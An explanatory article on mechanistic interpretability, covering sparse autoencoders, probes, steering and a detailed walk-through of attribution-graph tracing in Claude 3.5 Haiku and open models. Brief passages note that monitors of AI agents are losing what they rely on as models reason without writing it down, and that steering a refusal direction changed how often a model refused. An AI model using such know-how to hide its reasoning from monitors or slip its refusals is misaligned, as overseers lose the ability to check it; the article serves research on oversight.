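# How reliable, skilled and costly is mechanistic interpretability? Using tools that read a neural network's computation

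## What interpretability tools read, and the three limits on their use

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computation inside a neural network, the steps between its input and its output. A network's developers design its training procedure but not the computation that results, and in most cases they do not know what that computation is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the attempt to recover it as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and test those hypotheses. When a hypothesis fails, they revise it or divide the network differently.

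The main alternative is to test only a model's behaviour, by giving it many inputs and scoring its outputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard behavioural tests as essential because they are fast and cheap. But these tests cannot distinguish a model whose method carries over to new inputs from one that gives the same answers using a shortcut that will fail on them. They can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Tools that read the internal computation could in principle do better on both counts, but whether they do in practice depends on how often their results are right, who runs them, and what the work costs.

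### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token. Then it adds that token to the text and runs again.

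Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two main components. The attention component moves information between token positions. In a sentence about Michael Jordan, for example, the model needs information from the position of "Jordan" to interpret "plays" (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). The other component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. It might combine "Michael Jordan" and "sport" into something like "this is about basketball". Much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen in the MLPs.

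Neither component overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total after attention has made its addition and before the MLP has. Apply the formula layer by layer and the final state comes out as the original embedding plus everything that every component added along the way. (The formula leaves out some normalisation steps. For a fixed input these amount to little more than a change of scale.) Because the total is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much one component contributed to one output, and a good deal of interpretability rests on that.

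An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes an input. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers produces 60,000 activations in the residual stream alone, each typically thousands of numbers long. Anyone who has the model's weights can print these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

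Early researchers looked for individual neurons, single entries in the list, that each stood for one concept. A neuron could fairly be called the neuron for blue, for example, if its value were high whenever the current token was "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and if turning it up by hand pushed the model towards talking about blue things. They found some neurons like this, but many others respond strongly to several concepts that, as far as people can tell, are unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Moving up to larger components doesn't avoid the problem, since Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention component, are polysemantic too.

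The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each neuron then takes part in at least two concepts, and turning one concept fully on also registers as minus one half on each of the other two. With thousands of neurons, a very large number of directions can be almost at right angles to each other, so this interference is small between any two concepts and stays tolerable as long as only a few are active at once.

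This popular account is probably a large part of the truth, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Researchers now mostly work with features. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the activations that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Its strength in a given activation is roughly how far the activation points in that direction. Treating features as straight-line directions is an approximation that works well for many concepts but badly for some, which seem to lie along curves or to need several dimensions at once. A researcher who finds one direction for a concept may also have missed others. For instance, a model's tendency to refuse requests may have several internal representations.

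The standard tool for finding features without deciding in advance what to look for is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder $D$ then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary. In the basic version, training minimises

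$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE should give up to use fewer features. The sum is a substitute for the number of active features, which would be the better thing to penalise. Small adjustments to the network don't change that number, so it can't guide training. Penalising the sum also lowers the strengths of features that ought to be high. Later designs avoid this, for example by keeping the $k$ largest strengths and setting all the others to zero.

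Training produces a dictionary of numbered directions, or features, without labels, because the formula doesn't refer to concepts. Someone has to work out what each feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is strongest. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated feature labelling goes wrong, reports that a dictionary usually has 16,384 to 262,144 features, each with dozens of example texts. People cannot check that many, so language models write most of the labels. There are no known correct labels to compare these with, so researchers score them using various metrics, which can give conflicting results for the same label. The dictionary itself also has faults. A general feature may fail to respond because a more specific one has absorbed its direction, and the reconstruction is never exact, so part of every activation is left unexplained.

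### Presence, cause and change

Suppose a text contains the sentence "I always enjoyed visiting Aunt Sally" and later the word "Aunt" again. A competent model will probably continue with "Sally". An operator (whoever runs the tool and interprets its output) could have several questions about this prediction, which require different tools.

One question is whether the activation at the second "Aunt", say halfway up the stack, already contains the information "Sally". To answer this with a probe, the operator collects activations from many texts, labels each for the property being tested, and trains a small classifier, often a linear one, to predict the label from the activation. Sawant and Krejčí compare probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. A quicker method, the logit lens, applies the model's own final scoring step to the halfway activation and lists the highest-scoring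 tokens. A verbaliser, a language model trained to describe an activation in ordinary text, can also address this question.

All of these show at most that the information is recoverable, and the later layers may never use it. A probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the property, as when a classifier for parts of speech is detecting how common a word is. One precaution is to train the same probe again on random labels and subtract that accuracy from the original. If the difference is small, the probe may have succeeded by memorising, and the operator has learned very little about the model.

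To find out which parts of the model caused it to output "Sally", the operator needs a circuit, the subset of components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers have found one for this behaviour in a small two-layer transformer with no MLPs. An attention head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Sally" contains the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a head in the second layer, called an induction head, matches that information, attends to "Sally", and raises its score. In large models the mechanism is messier, and whole heads and MLPs are too coarse to interpret, so some tools instead draw an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt whose nodes are features. A circuit can describe either a behaviour over a set of prompts or a single output on a single prompt, and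 evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the other.

Then there is the question of what happens if a part is changed. An intervention means altering an internal value on purpose and observing the output. The operator can switch off the induction head and see whether "Sally" loses its lead. Or the operator can run the model on the same text with "Mary" in place of "Sally", copy one activation from that run into the original run, and check whether the prediction switches to "Mary". Steering is a related technique, in which the operator adds a chosen direction $v$ to an activation:

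$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ controls the strength. Researchers commonly compute $v$ as the average activation on prompts that produce one behaviour minus the average on prompts that produce the opposite behaviour. Doing this with refusing and complying let researchers strongly change how often a model refused.

Interventions provide the best available evidence about causes, which is why Barez and colleagues count a study as mechanistic only if it includes some. But a component may still matter even if switching it off changes nothing, because networks often carry the same information along several routes. Successful steering shows that a direction influences the behaviour, but not how the model produces it. One vector can easily move several features at once.

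### Reliability, legibility and cost

In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a verbaliser called a natural language autoencoder, which learns to describe activations by having a second model rebuild each activation from its description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) names reliability, legibility and cost as the main difficulties of using it in practice. The limits of the field's other tools fall under the same three headings, if legibility also includes the skill needed to get any output at all.

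A tool is reliable if it gives a true and useful answer on the input at hand. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbaliser on a prompt containing a rhyming couplet, some of its descriptions referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. Anyone can catch that error by looking at the prompt, but a false statement about what the model was planning would be much harder to catch. A description that consisted only of "this is a poem" would be correct but would help nobody. Good average performance is also not enough, because an operator with one puzzling output needs to know whether the tool has worked on that output.

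Expertise and legibility limit who can run the tool and how quickly they can read its output. For a single token, an SAE returns a list of numbered features and their strengths, which a newcomer will find hardly more readable than the activation it came from. An experienced user looks up the labels, distrusts some of them, reads the example texts and forms a view, then repeats this for the next token. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists the need for expertise among the barriers to wider adoption, because users must understand model internals deeply and be familiar with specialised software libraries. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents an interface for people who do not program, likewise finds that existing tools are for researchers and that people cannot read their output directly. Users also need to know what they cannot conclude from the output. *PatchLens* cites evidence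 that even machine-learning practitioners trust interpretability tools too much and apply them beyond what the methods support, although most of the research on how people use such tools concerns simpler ones that rank the importance of inputs.

Cost covers both computing and human hours. Someone has to train an SAE before an operator can look up a single feature, and a standard SAE fits only one location in one model. The computing needed to run a tool varies enormously. A linear probe needs one short calculation per activation, while a verbaliser writes a passage of text for each one, so describing a long conversation token by token takes far more text than the conversation contains. Human hours are easier to overlook. A probe takes little computing to run, but someone had to assemble the labelled examples, and a circuit may take many rounds of experiment before anyone believes it.

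It helps to consider these limits separately, because progress on one can hide a failure on another. For example, an explanation in fluent English is quick to read even if it is false. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often demonstrate how understandable an explanation is but pay less attention to whether it matches the model's computation, a habit that rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. Checking faithfulness requires interventions, which take more skill and more computing.

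Interpretability tools and their limits matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Monitors of AI agents commonly read the agents' actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties such monitors rely on are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the institute's tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. The activations are the only record of such unwritten steps.

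## Tracing one prompt step by step

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model may take both steps internally, or it may have seen so many similar sentences in training that it goes straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". It writes neither step down and answers "Austin" either way, so its output doesn't show which process it used.

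Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used this prompt to introduce attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. Anthropic published both papers in March 2025. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used the core of the method, tracing paths between features one step at a time and keeping only those that contributed most. The method worked on the Dallas prompt, but the Anthropic team reports satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

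### Training the cross-layer transcoder

An SAE rebuilds an activation from features, which shows what is present at one location. Tracing a computation requires features that stand in for the computation itself. A transcoder provides them by using features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

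Let $h'_\ell$ be the residual stream that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads, and $y_\ell$ that MLP's output. The CLT computes feature strengths $a_\ell$ and a reconstruction $\hat{y}_\ell$:

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, h'_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a_k .$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}$ measures how far the residual stream points in each feature's direction. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Each decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to\ell}$ holds what the features of layer $k$ write to layer $\ell$. The reconstruction for layer 10 therefore sums contributions from features in layers 1 to 10.

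Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}_\ell$ and $y_\ell$, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty passes each feature's strength (scaled by the size of its decoder vectors) through a tanh function, which levels off. Making an already strong feature stronger therefore adds little to the penalty, which should reduce the tendency of basic SAEs to make features too weak.

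Letting features write to many layers shortens the graphs. Models often repeat the same information across layers, apparently to keep it from being drowned out as the residual stream grows. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed them all into features in layer 1. This is much easier to read but may misrepresent the model. In the layer-by-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features went on to reinforce each other, and if the model does that, the CLT graph does not show it.

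For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers used a CLT with 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest Haiku CLT, which was this size, was trained on about 16 billion tokens and had an average of 235 features active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the features miss a substantial part of what the MLPs do.

People choose the CLT's size and how heavily to penalise active features. Training is then automatic, and the same CLT can be used for every later prompt on that model. The team aimed for at most a few hundred active features per token because, in early trials, that gave graphs they could interpret.

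### A replacement model for one prompt

Putting the CLT's reconstructions in place of all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. It is a rough copy, because an error in one layer changes the input to the next and the errors build up. On a smaller, 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so it was harder than ordinary text.)

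A copy that might not even output "Austin" would be a poor guide to why the original does. So the software builds a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. It first runs the original model on the Dallas prompt and records what happens inside. Then it runs the CLT version with two corrections. It fixes the attention patterns, and the divisors that the model uses for normalisation, at their recorded values. It also adds back, at every layer and token position, whatever the CLT got wrong:

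$$\varepsilon_\ell = y_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell .$$

These differences become the error nodes of the graph. With them included, the local replacement model exactly reproduces every activation and output score of the original model.

The match is true by construction, so it is not evidence that the features are good. A terrible CLT would match too, with nearly everything in the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. Researchers can only tell whether the local replacement model works in the same way as the original by perturbing both and comparing the results.

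No human judgement enters at this stage, apart from the choice of the prompt and of the output token to explain.

### Computing the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the features active at each position, the error nodes, and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\; e_t .$$

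Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source on this prompt, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ describes how a vector written at the source's position and layer $\ell$ arrives at the target's position and layer, through the residual stream and the attention heads. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads. The formula is simpler for a token embedding or an error node because each writes a single vector. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there.

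The attention patterns have to stay fixed because the way an attention head computes them is not linear. For each token position, the head compares activations with each other and converts the results into proportions, adding up to one, over that position and the earlier ones. These proportions are the attention pattern. The head then collects information from those positions in those proportions. With the pattern fixed, this step is linear, so doubling the information at one position doubles its contribution.

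Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Dallas feature has strength 5 and affects a feature at the last token through one head. The head gives the Dallas position a proportion of 0.4, and each unit that arrives adds 1.5 to the target feature. The weight $w$ is then 0.6 and the edge is 3. If the attention pattern is held fixed, doubling the Dallas feature to 10 doubles the edge to 6. In the real model, a stronger Dallas feature might also raise the proportion from 0.4 to 0.7, which would make the contribution 10.5, so no single weight could describe the connection at both strengths.

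Normalisation causes the same difficulty, since it divides by a quantity that depends on the whole activation, and fixing the divisor removes it. The MLPs would be the remaining nonlinear part, but the CLT features have taken their place. So the total input to a feature, before its threshold, is simply the sum of its incoming edges:

$$p_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

This lets an operator read the graph as a complete account of where a feature's activity came from. But the graph shows only what information moved from "Dallas" to later positions, not why the attention heads attended to "Dallas", which for some prompts is the main thing the operator needs to explain.

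Software computes all of these weights. One backward pass from a target node gives all of its incoming edges, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features, and so with prompt length. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to open models, limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

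### Pruning

Nobody can read a graph with millions of edges, so an algorithm removes most of it. It takes the absolute value of every edge weight and divides so that each node's incoming edges add up to one. Call the resulting table $\bar{A}$. If the Texas features supply 0.3 of the input to a "say Austin" feature, and that feature supplies 0.2 of the input to the output "Austin", the path through both contributes 0.06. (These numbers are also invented.) Adding up paths of every length gives

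$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I .$$

The sum is finite because edges only run forward through the network. The algorithm gets each node's total influence on the output tokens from $B$, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. By default, it keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

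Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep graphs to a manageable size without losing important paths. For one prompt about an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, while keeping 95% of the influence left 236. The smaller graph is easier to read but accounts for less of the important nodes' input, scoring 0.70 on that measure compared with 0.87 for the larger one. The algorithm also discards signs before ranking, so a node that pushes against "Austin" counts as much as an equally strong one that pushes for it. The operator has to look at the edges to tell which it is.

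### Reading and grouping the features

People do most of the work from here on. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and its features have numbers but no descriptions yet.

The operator opens the graph in an interactive viewer and clicks on a node. The viewer lists the node's strongest inputs and the nodes it contributes to most. It also shows texts on which the node's feature is active, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and the output tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses. The operator reads these, writes a label, and follows an edge to the next node. Lindsey and colleagues describe the interface as fairly complex and warn that it "takes some time to become proficient at using".

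Some features are easy to interpret. Early-layer features often respond to one word, and late-layer features often promote one word. On the Dallas prompt, four features respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". Others are more general. One responds to "capitals", but also to later parts of questions about state capitals and to the second character of 省会, the Chinese word for a provincial capital. Another responds to phrases for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian and (somewhat garbled) German. Some output features consistently promote certain tokens but activate on texts with no clear pattern, so the promoted tokens are a better guide to interpreting them than the texts.

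Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and take more work to label. The Anthropic team sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human ones more reliable, though these were not very reliable either. When the team studied how the model adds two-digit numbers, it could check its labels against every possible sum, and it found numerous mistakes in those it had based on example texts alone. For instance, it had labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when the feature actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Few subjects allow such a check, so an operator who mislabels a feature about geography or refusals will probably never find out.

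Then the operator groups features into supernodes. The "capital" features represent slightly different things, but they all seem to have the same role on this prompt, so Lindsey and colleagues put them into one supernode called "capital". Which differences to ignore depends on the prompt. In the acronym example, the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They went into one group because only the word's first letter mattered there, but it might be wrong to merge them on a prompt about watches.

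Ameisen and colleagues suggest, as rules of thumb, that the members of a supernode should generally promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried to automate the grouping, for example by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar connections, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. They describe grouping by hand as labour-intensive and likely to lose information. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce this labour.

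### From the graph to a hypothesis

Once the features are grouped, the Dallas graph becomes a diagram of a few boxes. The "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features. The "capital" features promote "say a capital" features, which promote any capital's name. "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin", which promotes the output "Austin".

So the graph supports the two-step account, but it does not rule out the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model goes through Texas and that a more direct route also contributes to the answer "Austin".

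All this describes the local replacement model. It is a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a simplified one because the operator left out most of the nodes and chose which of the rest to draw.

### Testing by intervention

To test the hypothesis, the researchers went back to the original model and inhibited one supernode at a time, setting each of its features to a negative multiple of its original strength rather than to zero. They then measured how the other supernodes and the output changed.

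Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. The diagram, in which two separate branches meet at "say Austin", predicted this pattern.

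The team also traced a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found "California" features where the first graph had "Texas" ones. When the team ran the original Dallas prompt with the Texas features inhibited and the California features activated, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state. The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could hardly have produced the capital of California. The result also suggests that the later part of the mechanism is fairly general, producing the capital of whichever state it receives. This generality seems to have limits, because the researchers had to inject the new features more strongly to change the answer in some cases where the new place was not a US state.

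However, the swap doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because strong enough interference can make a minor route dominate. It also tests only this prompt. A joint review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". These graphs can show how the model got to Austin here, but not directly how it stores facts about capitals in general.

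### When agreement is guaranteed

Some of the agreement between such experiments and the graph is automatic, and an operator needs to know which part.

Strengthening a feature is more complicated when it writes to many layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the change at layer 2 may cause the change at layer 3. If so, adding the feature's vectors at both layers while the model runs would count the same effect twice, and over many layers the excess could become large.

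Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. The operator picks an intervention layer, say layer 10. The software first calculates what the MLP outputs up to that layer would be if the chosen features had different strengths and nothing else had reacted. It then holds the outputs at those values. After that layer, the model runs normally, except that the attention patterns stay as they were.

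Up to layer 10, then, the intervention can affect other features only through the direct, linear connections that the edges already describe. If the graph has an edge from a Dallas feature to a Texas feature that reads at or before layer 10, inhibiting the Dallas feature must change the Texas feature by the predicted amount, even if the hypothesis is wrong. So at least part of the fall in the Texas features may have been certain in advance, depending on the layers involved.

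Beyond the intervention layer, the original model's own MLPs process the change, and the prediction can fail. A direct effect may be real but outweighed by mechanisms missing from the graph. Or a chain of several steps, from Dallas through Texas to "say Austin", may exist in the replacement model but not in the original. The experiment mainly tests these knock-on effects, and Lindsey and colleagues treat the effect on the model's actual output as the most important evidence. By that standard, an output of "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence than a drop in the Texas features.

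An alternative called iterative patching recalculates the features inside the range, so it captures the knock-on effects there, at least as the replacement model predicts them. But it has to convert activations into features and back at each layer, and the errors can cascade.

The operator also has a good deal of freedom in setting up a test, including the strength of the intervention and the layer where it is applied. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the "say _A" group, which contained a single feature, had only a minor effect on the output until the researchers went to minus five times its original strength. They suspect that such overcompensation is necessary because their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. That is plausible, but an unusually strong intervention may also have effects that never occur in normal use. To choose the layer, the team typically tried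 several and used the one with the largest effect. Neither choice makes the Sacramento result doubtful, since it is hard to produce the right capital by accident, but both matter more where the predicted effect is just that some number will fall. One safeguard, which Lindsey and colleagues used, is to fix the labels and groups before running any intervention.

### What outsiders can run

Outsiders can look at the graphs Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they cannot trace new prompts on it, because the method needs the model's weights. Free tools exist for models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced circuit-tracer, a library built by participants in its fellowship programme, along with a graph viewer on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website.

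To use the *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the user names a model and a set of transcoders and supplies a prompt. The library computes the graph, prunes it and opens it in a viewer, where the user can label nodes, pin the important ones and group them. The user can then set any feature to any value and see how the output changes, for one token or over a longer continuation. The library does not train transcoders, so someone must already have trained a set for the model.

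Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a CLT of 2.5 million features. They again found Texas features between Dallas and Austin. Before the intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441. They multiplied the Texas features by minus four, set the California features to ten times their original values, and used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303, and "Austin" fell to 0.087. "San", which may be the start of another Californian city, came second at 0.112. The finding thus holds in a second model from a different company, although the researchers had to use large multipliers to change the answer.

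To repeat this, the user has to select constrained patching, because the library uses iterative patching by default.

Neuronpedia's viewer requires no programming. According to Hanna and colleagues, it makes graphs on demand for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B and adds labels written by a language model. Users can save and share graphs, and on Gemma-2 2B they can run interventions by pinning a node and clicking a button. People had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by August 2025, according to the joint review. A version Neuronpedia launched in 2026 also traces attention, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS.

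The library itself covers more models. The package page for *circuit-tracer* version 0.5.0 lists the following, where "per-layer" means a separate transcoder for each layer:

| Model | Sizes (parameters) | Transcoders available |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | per-layer |
| Gemma-3 | 270 million to 27 billion | per-layer |
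| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | cross-layer |

Decode Research, which now maintains the library, added an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model in April 2026, according to its version notes, *Releases*. Gemma-2 2B runs on a free online notebook. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 gigabytes of memory to run it locally, and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models.

A model can be on the list and still not work fully. When the library first supported Gemma-3, in January 2026, users could compute graphs for most sizes but could not view them, because the files of example texts weren't ready. For the versions of Gemma-3 trained to follow instructions, the library now rejects any prompt that lacks the markers for the start of the text and the start of the user's turn. A more worrying bug affected one type of transcoder for Llama-3.2 1B and Gemma-3. Until it was fixed later that January,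 the library made the error nodes too large. Anyone who traced a prompt with these transcoders would have concluded that the features explained less of the computation than they did, and could not have detected the mistake from the graph.

If a model has no transcoders, a researcher has to train some before studying it this way. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for cross-layer transcoders and their attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a set of per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3 4B to follow how the model handles both images and text. Software computed and pruned the graphs, and human experts worked out the final circuits from them. Hanna and colleagues likewise call labelling and grouping "highly manual", and their library leaves both to the user.

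## When a trace succeeds and when it fails

The Dallas prompt is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published case studies from those. An operator tracing a new prompt needs to know what that estimate covers and how to recognise a failed trace, preferably before spending an hour on it.

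### What the one-quarter estimate covers

The estimate is an informal judgement by expert users. The team had developed the method, chosen the prompts, and decided for itself when it was satisfied. It said the figure was hard to quantify precisely and did not report how many prompts the estimate was based on.

To measure accuracy, researchers would have to fix a sample of prompts in advance, define success, and check how often the explanations were true. How satisfying a graph is doesn't show whether it is correct. Even in the successful cases, the team believes it found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The prompts in the case studies were also short and fairly simple. Tracing prompts from real use will probably succeed less than a quarter of the time, while tracing short factual questions might succeed more often.

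A second number, 50%, is easy to confuse with this one. It comes from a test by Ameisen and colleagues, which compared the top tokens of their 18-layer research model with those of its full replacement model, so it does not describe Claude 3.5 Haiku. A trace can still be useful when the top tokens differ, because the graph describes the local replacement model, which has the errors added back. A match also doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the graph.

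The 2025 joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others describes what several groups found when they rebuilt the method, but gives no comparable success rate. One open problem it lists is measuring how long researchers take to form a correct hypothesis about a new behaviour, so that they can compare tools. The one-quarter figure is therefore best read as one team's impression of one model in March 2025. Newer tools, such as those that also trace attention, could have a different success rate.

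### Error nodes and unfamiliar text

A CLT can reveal a computation only if it has learned the relevant features. Any part of the computation it has not captured goes into error nodes, where a traced path ends. Ameisen and colleagues give an extreme example in which Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, for password-stealing malware. The graph contained refusal features at the end of the prompt, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Obscure people and topics cause the same problem because the CLT is less likely to have learned features for them.

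This failure is the easiest to recognise, since an operator can measure it before reading a single feature. Let $I_{\mathrm{emb}}$ be the total influence on the output that starts from the prompt's token embeddings, and $I_{\mathrm{err}}$ the total that starts from error nodes. The replacement score is

$$R = \frac{I_{\mathrm{emb}}}{I_{\mathrm{emb}} + I_{\mathrm{err}}}.$$

A second measure, the completeness score, is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. On one prompt, a graph built from a CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph built from per-layer transcoders scored nearly the same for completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement.

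The gap arises because small losses multiply along a path. Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from explained sources. Three steps back from the output, only about half of the influence is still on explained paths ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). An operator who looks only at completeness could think a graph is nearly finished when most of its paths lead to something unexplained.

Ameisen and colleagues found these scores useful for flagging prompts on which the method performs poorly. Even the graphs in the published case studies contain significant contributions from error nodes. The joint review found that in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

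### When attention makes the choice

A graph can have few errors and still leave out an important mechanism, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. When the Anthropic team gave Haiku a version of the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph showed direct edges from "Sally" in the prompt to "Sally" in the output but omitted the induction mechanism that connects them. Older methods had already revealed that mechanism in much smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the new method is a step backwards in this respect.

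The same gap is more serious when nobody knows the answer in advance. The team asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answered B. In the graph, this answer comes from a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team then searched manually and found three features that seem to respond to the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these play a crucial role. How they direct the model's attention to "B" is still partly conjecture.

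An operator can recognise this failure by a short, strong path from a word in the prompt to the same word in the output, with nothing along it to justify choosing that word over the alternatives. Sometimes only part of the explanation is missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the value of 5cos(23423), rounded down, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The graph showed that it got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5, but not why it attended to the user's answer.

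### Features that matter by being inactive

Attribution graphs are short enough to read because they contain only the features that are active on the prompt. But a model's response can also depend on a feature being suppressed. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default in conversations with users, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, an operator has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the default graph leaves them out.

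Operators can recognize this failure from the question they are asking. A graph can help explain why a model refused, but it is much less likely to help explain why it didn't.

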